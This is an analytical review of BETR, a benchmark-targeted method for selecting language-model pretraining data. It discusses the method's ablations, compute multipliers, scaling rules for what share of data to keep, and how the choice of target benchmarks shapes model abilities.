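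The classifier only roughly reproduces the ranking. Its accuracy on unseen documents was about 75%, presumably measured on balanced classes, since always answering "no" on the unbalanced sample would be right 90% of the time. If the classifier makes errors equally often in both classes, it would label about 30% of the whole pool as positive, and only a quarter of those documents would belong to the top tenth. BETR uses a stricter threshold, so the share among the documents it keeps is higher, but the final training set probably still includes many documents that are not close to any question.

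The classifier also discards some of the information in the ranks, since documents at rank 1 and rank 150 both count as positives. Like other quality filters, BETR then keeps everything above a threshold, so the selection doesn't preserve the proportions of the target set. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried explicit distribution matching, including optimal transport, a method for aligning two distributions. They found ranking simpler and easier to scale.

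### Fine-grained targets

To find out which parts of the method matter, the team varied them one at a time. For each version, they selected 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. The scores below are average accuracies on the ten target benchmarks. Without selection, the average was 56.0%.

When Mizrahi and colleagues trained ten models on the same selected text, with different starting parameters and data order, these averages had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, so gaps of less than 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

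Accuracy depended heavily on how finely the method represents the target set:

| Target used for ranking | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each example separately | 62.2 |
| Clusters of similar examples | 60.3–60.6 |
| One average vector per benchmark | 59.5 |
| One average vector for all benchmarks | 58.3 |

Averaging all the examples into one vector loses most of the gain. The average of a lichen question, a pronoun puzzle and a trivia question doesn't represent any of them well, and the pages closest to it are likely to be vaguely similar to all of them. DCLM-Baseline, a general-purpose filter, scored 61.0% at this scale, and BETR beat it only when it treated every example as a separate target.

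The choice between mean and maximum had an effect of about the same size. Scoring documents by their closeness to any one example gave 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for average closeness to all of them. The second figure is almost identical to the result for a single average vector, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. If all the vectors have length 1, then

(1/M) Σᵢ (bᵢ · d) = b̄ · d

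where b̄ is the average of the example vectors. Sorting documents by their mean cosine is therefore the same as sorting them by similarity to the average vector. BETR averages values of ranks instead of cosines, so the match isn't exact, but both versions reward the same kind of generic closeness.

CRISP lost accuracy when its clusters became too small for the target questions to cover. BETR avoids this problem because it sets no fixed boundaries around its questions. It continues down each question's list to less similar documents until the selection is full.

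### Embedding models

The team tested four embedding models. They also tested one of the four with a reranker, a slower model that processes a query and a document together and scores how well they match.

| Embedding model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Arctic-Embed L 2.0 | 62.5 |
| GTE-Large v1.5, alone | 62.2 |
| The same model with a reranker | 62.2 |
| GTE-Base v1.5 | 61.9 |
| GTE-Qwen2 1.5B | 60.1 |

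Three of the four embedding models performed within noise of each other, but GTE-Qwen2, the largest, scored about two points lower, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the choice of embedding model has minimal impact, and they do not explain the gap. A developer who picks an embedding model by size could lose a third of the gain over unfiltered text.

The reranker test is also weak evidence. The team applied the reranker to the top 1,000 documents per benchmark. If that means 1,000 for each of the ten benchmarks, it affected at most 10,000 of the million positives. Most of those would have been positives without the reranker, and the classifier doesn't use their order.

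*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which proposes a competing method called NAG, raises the more basic objection that embeddings from a model's last layer, like those BETR uses, often mix a text's meaning with its surface style. A page of lichen quiz questions without answers might then rank above a good explanation of symbiosis because it is written like a benchmark. Comparing embedding models can't rule this out, since they may all have the same weakness.

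The general approach seems to work with a cruder measure of similarity. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) at the company BluBridge built their own version in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. They embedded about a million documents with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and scored each document by its highest cosine similarity instead of its best rank. They then trained a fastText classifier to separate about 90,000 top-scoring documents from an equal number of others.

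Gowtham and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of the selected text. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 53.8% according to their table, but 53.3% according to their text. Accuracy was 51.4% with OpenHermes and ELI5 as the positive examples, as in DCLM, and 49.5% with a larger neural classifier trained on existing quality-filtered datasets. They did not remove benchmark questions from the training data, so contamination may account for some of the advantage. Their experiment also changed too many things at once to show whether ranks are better than cosines.

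### Better classifiers, but no better selection

FastText ignores word order beyond pairs of adjacent words, so a language model should be better at recognising the documents that BETR scores highly. Mizrahi and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models to do this, with 85 million and 302 million parameters. They trained each both as a classifier that predicts whether a document is in the top tenth and as a regressor that predicts its score.

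| Scoring model | Accuracy at finding the top tenth (%) | Average benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 75.4 | 62.2 |
| 85M classifier | 79.8 | 61.8 |
| 302M classifier | 82.4 | 61.6 |
| 85M regressor | – | 61.5 |
| 302M regressor | – | 61.9 |

The language models reproduced the ranking more accurately than fastText, but the text they selected was no better for training. All four of their results are slightly lower than fastText's, though the differences are no larger than about two standard deviations, so they don't clearly show that the extra accuracy did harm.

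Mizrahi and colleagues say they can't explain this. The useful part of the ranking may be fairly coarse, such as a page's subject and register, and word counts may already capture it. The finer distinctions that a language model learns might only reflect quirks of the embedding model. Alternatively, fastText's mistakes may help by adding variety to a selection that would otherwise stay very close to the target questions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

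A fastText classifier can score billions of documents on CPUs, whereas scoring 24 trillion tokens with a 302-million-parameter model would take about as much compute as embedding them.

### Why not classify benchmark text directly?

Mizrahi and colleagues got a better model with BETR's embedding step than without it. For the version without it, they trained fastText with benchmark questions as positives and web pages as negatives, then kept the pages that looked most like questions. This classifier was 99.5% accurate at its own task, but the model trained on its selection averaged only 59.7%. BETR's classifier was 75.6% accurate, and its model averaged 62.3%.

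A question followed by a short answer looks unlike almost any web page, so a classifier trained to separate benchmark questions from web pages can use length, layout and a few typical phrases, without learning anything about science. Those features may be of little use when it then has to rank billions of web pages, nearly all of which are obviously not benchmark questions, and decide whether a page about symbiosis is better than one about mortgages. BETR's classifier is trained on web pages in both classes, so it can't rely on that shortcut and has to learn which subjects and ways of writing are more common in pages similar to the questions. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that this harder task produces stronger features for selection.

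The way fastText learns makes this plausible. After each training text, it changes the weights a in proportion to

(y − s) v̄

where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, s is the classifier's current score and v̄ is the average vector of the text. Once the layout alone gives the lichen question a score of 0.99, the factor y − s is only 0.01. The word "algae" then gains very little weight, even though it would be a useful clue when the classifier ranks web pages.

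However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of task difficulty, because BETR's classifier also learns from about a million full-length positives, while the direct classifier has roughly 14,000 short ones. Many words that matter for the benchmarks may appear only once or twice in the questions but thousands of times in the pages close to them. The advantage could come from this larger vocabulary.

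Another result in the same paper suggests that direct classification isn't always worse. DCLM-Baseline, a direct classifier with OpenHermes and ELI5 as positives, scored 61.0%. When Mizrahi and colleagues used those two collections as the target for BETR, it scored 60.2%, so the embedding step didn't help there and may have done some harm. Many of the texts in OpenHermes and ELI5 are explanations several paragraphs long. These are much closer to ordinary web pages than benchmark questions are, so a direct classifier has more to learn from them.

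Even with benchmark questions as positives, direct classification achieved more than half of BETR's gain over unfiltered text, 3.7 of 6.3 points.

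## BETR's gains at fixed compute, and how much data to keep

The experiments used to choose BETR's design all trained models with about 7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens. A filter that performs best at that scale might not do so in a larger run, and a single comparison gives little indication of how much compute the filter saves. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore trained more than 500 models and fitted curves that predict benchmark accuracy from training compute.

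### From 53 models to a curve

The study covered 11 datasets, each a data pool paired with a selection method. The team trained 53 models on each dataset, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens. Runs took from about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the study's total compute was about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, equivalent to 44 runs in the common setting of 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens.

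Training loss can't rank the datasets because some text is easier to predict. The team fitted the Chinchilla formula to each model's loss on unseen text from its own dataset. The fitted term E, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, was 1.69 for the whole of Nemotron-CC, 1.50 for the top 10% by BETR score, and 1.29 for the top 3%.

Mizrahi and colleagues instead measured each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte. Those answers are the same for every model. The prediction then takes two steps. The first uses the Chinchilla formula again, this time to predict the loss L on a benchmark from model size and training tokens. The second converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

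accuracy = a₁ / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))) + a₂

Here k is positive, so accuracy rises as the loss falls, quickly near L₀ and slowly far from it. The team fitted both formulas separately for every benchmark and dataset, because two models with the same loss can differ in accuracy if they were trained on different data. They repeated the fits on thousands of random resamples of the models to estimate the uncertainty.

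For example, with the published parameters for ARC-Easy on Nemotron-CC, the first formula predicts a loss of 0.70 bits per byte without selection and 0.63 with BETR for a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The second formula converts these losses into accuracies of 77.8% and 82.5%. Models the team trained at about this scale scored 78.8% and 83.4%, so both predictions are about a point too low, but the predicted gain of 4.7 points is close to the measured gain of 4.6.

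Models usually answer MMLU questions by letter. The loss predicts accuracy poorly in that format, so the team used likelihood scoring for the curves.

To find the best accuracy for a given compute budget, the team looked for the model size that minimised the loss. The optimum was about 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter for every selection method, lower than Chinchilla's 20, so better data didn't change the best way to divide compute between a larger model and a longer run.

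### The compute multipliers

On the ARC-Easy curves above, a BETR model would need only about a twelfth of the compute to reach the unfiltered model's 77.8%. A different accuracy level would give a different ratio. The team divided the range of accuracies into bins, calculated the ratio in each bin that both curves reach, and averaged the ratios. For average accuracy on the ten target benchmarks, this gives the following multipliers:

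| BETR compared with | DCLM-RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-CC HQ | – | 2.8 |

Nemotron-CC HQ contains all documents, real and synthetic, that NVIDIA's classifiers rated high-quality. The other selections keep the top 10% of tokens.

The paper's abstract gives a multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, which does not appear in the detailed results and is probably an average over the two pools. Dividing BETR's 4.7 by DCLM-Baseline's multipliers over unfiltered text, 2.6 and 1.9, gives 1.81 and 2.47, which average 2.14. For a developer working with one of the pools, the figure for that pool is more useful than the average.

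BETR's multiplier over unfiltered text is the same on Nemotron-CC and DCLM-RefinedWeb. Its lead over DCLM-Baseline is larger on Nemotron-CC because DCLM-Baseline does worse there. Li and colleagues chose that filter's positive examples by testing them on DCLM-RefinedWeb, so it may suit that pool better. The multipliers have no error bars, so small differences between them may not be meaningful.

### What two points of accuracy are worth

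The team also trained models of 6.7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times the usual length. Each run took about 6 × 10²² FLOPs and used 209 tokens per parameter, a ratio closer to commercial practice. The table shows average accuracy on the ten target benchmarks at both lengths.

| Selection method | DCLM-RefinedWeb, 140B tokens | DCLM-RefinedWeb, 1.4T | Nemotron-CC, 140B | Nemotron-CC, 1.4T |
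|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Nemotron-CC HQ | – | – | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 61.0 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| BETR | 62.3 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 67.5 |

After the longer run, BETR leads DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on one pool and 1.6 on the other. This sounds small for a method that is supposed to halve the cost of training, but extra compute also buys few points at this stage. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, ten times the training raised DCLM-Baseline's score by only 3.8 points. If accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 1.7 points is worth a factor of

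10^(1.7/3.8) ≈ 2.8

This multiplier is higher than the 1.8 from the fitted curves, partly because adding tokens to a model of fixed size is an inefficient way to use compute. A developer who also enlarged the model would gain more than 3.8 points from the same tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 1.7 points would correspond to a smaller multiplier.

The same arithmetic shows why a compute multiplier estimated from two runs is unreliable. The difference between two runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.2 in compute. An error of two standard deviations is equivalent to a factor of 1.5. Fitting curves to 53 models per dataset averages out much of this noise.

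BETR's lead over unfiltered text roughly halved with longer training, from 6.3 to 3.2 points on DCLM-RefinedWeb and from 5.1 to 2.6 on Nemotron-CC. MMLU accounts for some of the change. At 140 billion tokens, the unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb model scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the BETR model scored 48.9%. This gap made up a third of BETR's average lead. By 1.4 trillion tokens, the unfiltered model had also learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, and it scored 54.6%.

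According to the abstract, BETR improves performance on nine of ten tasks at all scales. This claim describes the fitted curves, and the results of individual runs are less consistent. In the long training run on Nemotron-CC, BETR beat every comparison method on seven benchmarks. It trailed at least one method on SciQ, Winogrande and WebQuestions (short factual questions that people typed into a search engine), though all three deficits are small enough to be noise.

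All of these scores come from models that had been pretrained but not yet post-trained to follow instructions and solve problems. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test whether BETR's advantage survives post-training, but they cite evidence from Li and colleagues that gains from better pretraining data usually do. They also used only English text, so BETR's gains on code and other languages are unknown. Its fastText classifier splits text at spaces, so code and many other languages would probably need a different tokenizer.

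Nobody seems to have repeated the study at a similar scale. In smaller experiments by other groups, BETR still improves results on targeted benchmarks, although rival methods often do as well or better. Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.34 billion parameters and compared BETR with a filter based on word frequencies. On the seven benchmarks that both methods targeted, BETR scored half a point higher than the filter when selecting from a DCLM pool and 1.2 points lower when selecting from FineWeb-Edu. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, NAG beat BETR by about one point on average when each method kept 20% of a 150-billion-token pool. These results support BETR's basic idea, but they can't confirm a compute multiplier at 7 billion parameters.

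### Why some tasks gain more than others

Results differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives multipliers over unfiltered text for DCLM-Baseline and BETR. PIQA asks how to carry out everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Benchmark | DCLM-RefinedWeb: DCLM-Baseline | DCLM-RefinedWeb: BETR | Nemotron-CC: DCLM-Baseline | Nemotron-CC: BETR |
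|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.7 | 13.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| SciQ | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| LAMBADA | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| WebQuestions | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Winogrande | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

On Nemotron-CC, BETR's multiplier ranges from 10.4 for ARC-Easy to 1.8 for Winogrande. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. A page about lichens or evaporation may directly answer a school science question like those in ARC-Easy. Winogrande questions require working out which noun a pronoun refers to, and almost any well-written text gives some practice at that, so few pages are especially useful for a filter to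 select.

The explanation fits those two benchmarks, but knowledge tests as a group don't benefit more than others. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test knowledge, but their multipliers are only 1.3 to 3.6. Their facts may be spread over so many subjects that no tenth of the web covers them well. PIQA, usually described as a test of common sense, has one of the highest multipliers.

A task's multiplier also depends on how quickly its accuracy improves with compute. At 140 billion tokens on Nemotron-CC, BETR raised PIQA by 3.4 points over unfiltered text and Winogrande by 4.3, yet PIQA's multiplier is five times as large as Winogrande's. Ten times as much unfiltered text raised PIQA by only 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 for Winogrande, so a given gain on PIQA takes more compute to match. These figures are approximate because Winogrande scores vary by more than a point between identical runs, but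 they show that a high multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement in accuracy.

The advantage of targeting a benchmark over using a general filter is also clearest on PIQA. DCLM-Baseline achieves a good part of BETR's saving on school science because its positive examples contain many explanations. On PIQA it does no better than unfiltered text, presumably because those examples don't train it to select pages about household repairs.

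### A rule for the kept share

Both BETR and DCLM-Baseline kept 10% of the tokens in these comparisons, a figure that Mizrahi and colleagues chose to make the comparison fair. To find out whether it was the best choice, they trained further sets of models on the top 3% and top 30% of Nemotron-CC by BETR score. The best share grew with compute. According to the fitted curves, 3% was best below about 10²¹ FLOPs, 10% at around 10²² and 30% beyond 10²³. They summarised the trend with a power law for the best kept share, in percent:

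F(C) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

At C = 10²⁰, C^0.25 is 10⁵, so the best share is 4%. At C = 10²³, C^0.25 is about 562,000, so the best share is 22%. The paper's summary gives 3% and 30% for these two budgets because those are the nearest shares the team tested. The team tested only four shares (3%, 10%, 30% and everything), so the results can't show whether the best share is 15% or 22%. Under the rule, the best share doubles whenever compute grows sixteenfold.

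A smaller set of experiments on DCLM-RefinedWeb gave a weaker trend, F(C) = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

The rules match for small runs but diverge for larger ones. NVIDIA had already cleaned, deduplicated and partly rewritten Nemotron-CC, so its lower-ranked documents may be less harmful than those in DCLM-RefinedWeb. If so, a developer would have to remeasure the exponent for each new pool.

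Extending the rules much further makes little sense. Under the first, the share of data kept reaches 100%, meaning no selection, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and under the second at about 10³⁰. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a power law may not hold as the share approaches 100%.

Both rules also assume that model size and training length grow together. When the team held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share grew much more slowly, in proportion to T^0.13, and 30% never became the best option below 10²⁴ FLOPs. This matters for developers who train small models on a lot of text. For a 6.6-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, the compute-based rule gives a share of 35%, while the fixed-size rule gives 13%. Lower-ranked documents seem to become useful mainly when the model is larger, rather than when it trains for longer.

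### The dispute over the trend

Nait Saada and colleagues, also at Apple, looked for the same pattern with ordinary quality classifiers and did not find it. They extended the experiments described earlier to several model sizes and training lengths. The best share of data to keep varied between settings, but they saw no clear trend after allowing for noise. They think the results probably differ because the BETR result relies on extrapolation.

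The criticism is valid for the largest compute budgets. The largest model used to fit BETR's curves took 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the claim that keeping 30% of the data is best at 10²³ FLOPs relies on extrapolating to almost 17 times that compute. The shift from 3% to 10% is better supported because it begins within the range of the experiments.

However, the experiments of Nait Saada and colleagues could easily have missed the trend. Their smallest run used 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and their largest listed configuration, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, used 9.4 × 10²⁰. Over that range, the BETR rule predicts that the best share of data to keep grows from 2% to 7%. Neighbouring shares of that size give similar models, and they compared raw benchmark accuracies, which are noisy at small scale. The BETR study smoothed its results by fitting losses first. The two studies also used different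 pools and scoring functions, so both could be correct.

Training models at 10²³ FLOPs on 10% and 30% of the same pool would test the disagreement. The closest thing to independent evidence is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the model developer Reflection sorted web text into 20 quality tiers. As its experiments got larger, the best setting went from keeping the top three tiers to keeping the top six. These tiers reflect general quality, not similarity to benchmarks, so the result supports the direction of the trend but not BETR's exponent.

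### When the selected data runs out

The kept-share rule assumes an unlimited supply of text at every quality level, but the top tenth of Nemotron-CC has only 630 billion tokens. The team's 1.4-trillion-token run must have gone through that selection more than twice. If the 6.6-billion-parameter model from the earlier example were trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would go through its 13% share about 18 times. Repetition reduces the value of a strict filter, so the best share in practice is probably larger than the rule suggests.

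In one experiment in *Introspective X Training* (2026), every document carried a quality label, and models trained on the top tier alone, the top two or the top three. Adding the lower tiers helped at every budget, and more so at larger ones. Beyond about 10²¹ FLOPs, models that saw only the top tier got worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting after they had used up the best text. The labels may have helped the other models learn from weaker documents, so without labels the top tier alone might be the better choice up to larger budgets.

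In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which filter is best when the supply of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from raw Common Crawl. The loosest kept about half, the rules behind RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data for as long as that improved the result, and measured loss on three cleaner datasets.

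The unfiltered sample gave the worst models at low compute and the best at high compute. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on most of the filtered versions. Results on ARC-Easy, PIQA and a third benchmark were noisier but broadly similar.

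Large models tolerated surprisingly bad text. When Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words randomly shuffled to the training data, a 330-million-parameter model improved with enough training. They suggest that a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. A small model may lack the capacity to keep such text separate from normal prose.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. For the full 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the crossover would come at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. That estimate extrapolates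 from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, so it is far more speculative than the BETR rule.

Their result also has a different cause. The unfiltered sample performs better partly because it has nearly eight times as much distinct text as the RefinedWeb version, which matters once a model has trained on all the data several times. In the BETR study, the best share of data to keep grew even though the team assumed no repetition. Both effects favour looser filters for larger models, but Mohri and colleagues did not test a benchmark-targeted filter, and they expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the limiting factor.

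A developer can also mix strictly filtered text with ordinary web text instead of choosing between a strict filter and a loose one. Another Apple paper, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), studies mixtures that include a small target collection, such as text in a rare language. Models could train on the target text 15 to 20 times before the benefit ran out, far more than when they trained on a single source. The best number of repetitions depended on the size of the collection, the model and the budget. If a similar figure held for BETR's 630 billion tokens, they could supply 9 to 13 trillion tokens of a 15-trillion-token run, with ordinary web text making up the rest. However, the paper's targets were scarce by nature, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to the highest-ranked part of a web crawl.

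*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, instead varies repetition by quality, repeating the best documents several times and less good ones fewer times. It reports that this beat flat filtering, which treats all documents above a threshold alike, at every level of repetition tested in a simulated run of 4.51 trillion tokens with limited data. BETR's classifier gives each document a continuous score, which could set the number of repetitions in the same way, but Mizrahi and colleagues tested only hard thresholds.

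## One benchmark, ten or thirty-nine: how the choice of targets changes the model

The BETR gains discussed so far were measured on the same ten benchmarks used to select the training data. Mizrahi and colleagues also varied the target benchmarks, keeping the general method the same, to see how closely a model's abilities follow the choice of targets.

They call the ten benchmarks Core. As a contrast, they built a second suite, Noncore, from the 53 tasks that Li and colleagues use to evaluate datasets, leaving out every task that overlaps with Core even partly. (Li and colleagues call their own 22-task subset CORE as well, but here the name always means BETR's ten.)

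Noncore has 39 benchmarks. Fifteen test symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic, maths word problems, logic puzzles and artificial tasks such as closing a string of brackets. Eight test reading comprehension, eight common sense, four language understanding and four world knowledge. Core has no benchmark devoted to arithmetic or symbol manipulation, although MMLU contains some maths questions. Other parts of the two suites are more alike. Noncore's OpenBookQA has elementary science questions much like those in Core's ARC, and its Jeopardy benchmark resembles Core's TriviaQA.

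With two benchmark suites, a developer can use BETR in two ways. In evaluation-aware targeting, the target set comes from the benchmarks later used to evaluate the model. In evaluation-blind targeting, it comes from other benchmarks, in the hope that targeting a wide range of tasks will select generally useful text.

### One benchmark at a time

The narrowest target is a single benchmark. Mizrahi and colleagues made ten selections from DCLM-RefinedWeb, one for each Core benchmark, and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens from each. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models, a model trained without selection, and one trained on data selected for all ten benchmarks.

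| Target | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 48.1 | 58.4 | 81.0 | 63.2 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 28.7 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 68.2 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| Winogrande | 69.2 | 27.7 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 21.7 | 54.6 |
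| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 42.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 48.9 | 59.9 | 81.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the model that targeted that benchmark scored highest. The exception was LAMBADA, where the model that targeted Winogrande scored 75.7% and the one that targeted LAMBADA scored 75.5%, a difference well within noise.

Targeting one benchmark lowered the score on the other only when the target was MMLU. Selecting data for MMLU gave 53.0% on MMLU but 50.8% on HellaSwag, 5.3 points lower than with no selection. Selecting for HellaSwag instead gave 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, which is near guessing level, but the unfiltered model's MMLU score was also near that level.

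Five of the ten specialists, those for HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, WebQuestions and Winogrande, had a lower average across Core than the unfiltered model. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, where every specialist except those for TriviaQA and WebQuestions scored between 15.6% and 25.7%, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model.

### Which benchmarks help each other

The scores also show which benchmarks benefit from the same text. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and MMLU form the clearest group. Targeting any one of them improved all four and raised MMLU by at least 20 points. Targeting either HellaSwag or PIQA, which both describe everyday activities, also improved the other. Targeting Winogrande improved HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA.

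Mizrahi and colleagues describe a division between knowledge and language tasks, but the knowledge tasks also fall into two groups. Targeting either TriviaQA or WebQuestions improved results on the other, yet targeting WebQuestions lowered ARC-Easy from 72.3% to 68.8% and left MMLU at 28.1%. A page that says where an actor was born can help a model answer trivia questions, but it is nearly useless for a science question about lichens.

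The 20-point gains on MMLU probably overstate how much the models learned, because part of each gain may come from learning to answer by letter. This may also explain why selecting for ARC lowered the MMLU score in the CRISP experiments, whose models were much smaller.

### What joint targeting recovers

If a developer could use the right specialist model for every benchmark, average accuracy would be 65.0%. The single model trained on data selected for all ten benchmarks scored 62.3%. That is a gain of 6.3 points over no selection, compared with 9.0 for the specialists.

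The joint model achieved 84% of the specialist's gain on MMLU, but only 44% on TriviaQA and 35% on WebQuestions. All the selections were the same size, so the joint one had less room for pages chosen for each of its ten benchmarks. This reduced the gains on the science benchmarks only a little, because those benchmarks have many of their nearest pages in common. Few of the pages chosen for other benchmarks are likely to contain answers to trivia questions, so much of the gain on TriviaQA was lost even though it had the largest share of the joint selection.

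How targets are combined may also matter. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* reports that merging six separate BETR selections gave slightly worse results than randomly selected text.

### Testing on benchmarks outside the target set

For the evaluation-blind test, Mizrahi and colleagues selected data for Noncore and measured accuracy on Core. DCLM-Baseline is the comparison.

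| Pool and training length | No selection | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, Noncore targets | BETR, Core targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, 140B tokens | 56.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, 1.4T | 63.3 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| Nemotron-CC, 140B | 59.5 | 62.2 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.4T | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 67.5 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Noncore-targeted models tie with DCLM-Baseline. On Nemotron-CC they lead by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Gaps of that size are at the edge of what chance could produce in a single pair of runs, but the fitted curves also show the Noncore-targeted models using compute more efficiently. BETR thus matched or slightly beat a strong general filter without using the evaluation benchmarks as targets.

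On two Core benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, the Noncore-targeted models scored below the models trained without selection, on both pools and at both training lengths. After the longer run on DCLM-RefinedWeb, for example, HellaSwag accuracy was 58.3% with Noncore targets and 60.5% without selection. These two benchmarks account for more than half of the difference between Noncore and Core targeting in that run, and all of it on Nemotron-CC. Noncore has several common-sense benchmarks, but apparently none that leads BETR to select the same descriptions of physical activity. Similarly, among unseen benchmarks, DsDm mainly improved those that resembled its targets.

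The test was also not completely blind. The Noncore questions did not overlap with Core, but Mizrahi and colleagues compared embedding models, scoring functions and classifiers by their results on Core. Those comparisons could have favoured design choices that suit Core, even when the targets came from elsewhere.

### Does a wider range of targets help?

Mizrahi and colleagues next used 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and all 39 Noncore benchmarks as targets, adding them in two random orders. Accuracy on Core stayed roughly flat from one to five targets, then rose steadily. The pattern was the same for both orders and both pools.

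They attribute the rise to diversity. In one order, the first five targets were law-school logic puzzles, SQuAD's reading comprehension questions, language identification, graduate-level science questions and simple arithmetic. It isn't surprising that text selected to match these was of limited use for Core. The next five included Jeopardy and Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions.

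The gain might also come from a few good matches rather than from variety, because every added benchmark increases the chance that one of the targets closely resembles something in Core. Or it might come from the size of the target set, which grew because the team used all the available Noncore questions instead of an equal number from each benchmark. Holding the number of questions constant would separate the effect of variety from that of size, but the paper does not report such a test.

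### Targeting a type of text

Mizrahi and colleagues also ran BETR with samples of text from different sources as targets instead of benchmark questions, selecting web documents similar to each sample. They trained the usual 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| Target | Average accuracy on Core (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| GitHub (code) | 52.3 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 52.6 |
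| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (question-and-answer forums) | 56.3 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 60.2 |
| DM Mathematics (maths exercises) | 60.4 |
| All of these sources | 59.6 |
| Noncore benchmarks | 60.9 |

Some reputable sources were poor targets. Selecting pages similar to scientific papers did more harm than good, and selecting for similarity to Wikipedia had no effect. The best single source was DM Mathematics, a collection of short maths problems with answers, even though Core consists mostly of science, trivia and common sense.

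One possible reason is that DM Mathematics consists of questions and answers, like OpenHermes, ELI5 and most benchmarks. Its level of difficulty may matter more, though, since StackExchange has the same format and was hardly better than no selection. The web pages closest to a school maths exercise are probably lessons and worked explanations for learners, while those closest to a StackExchange post may be technical discussions between specialists.

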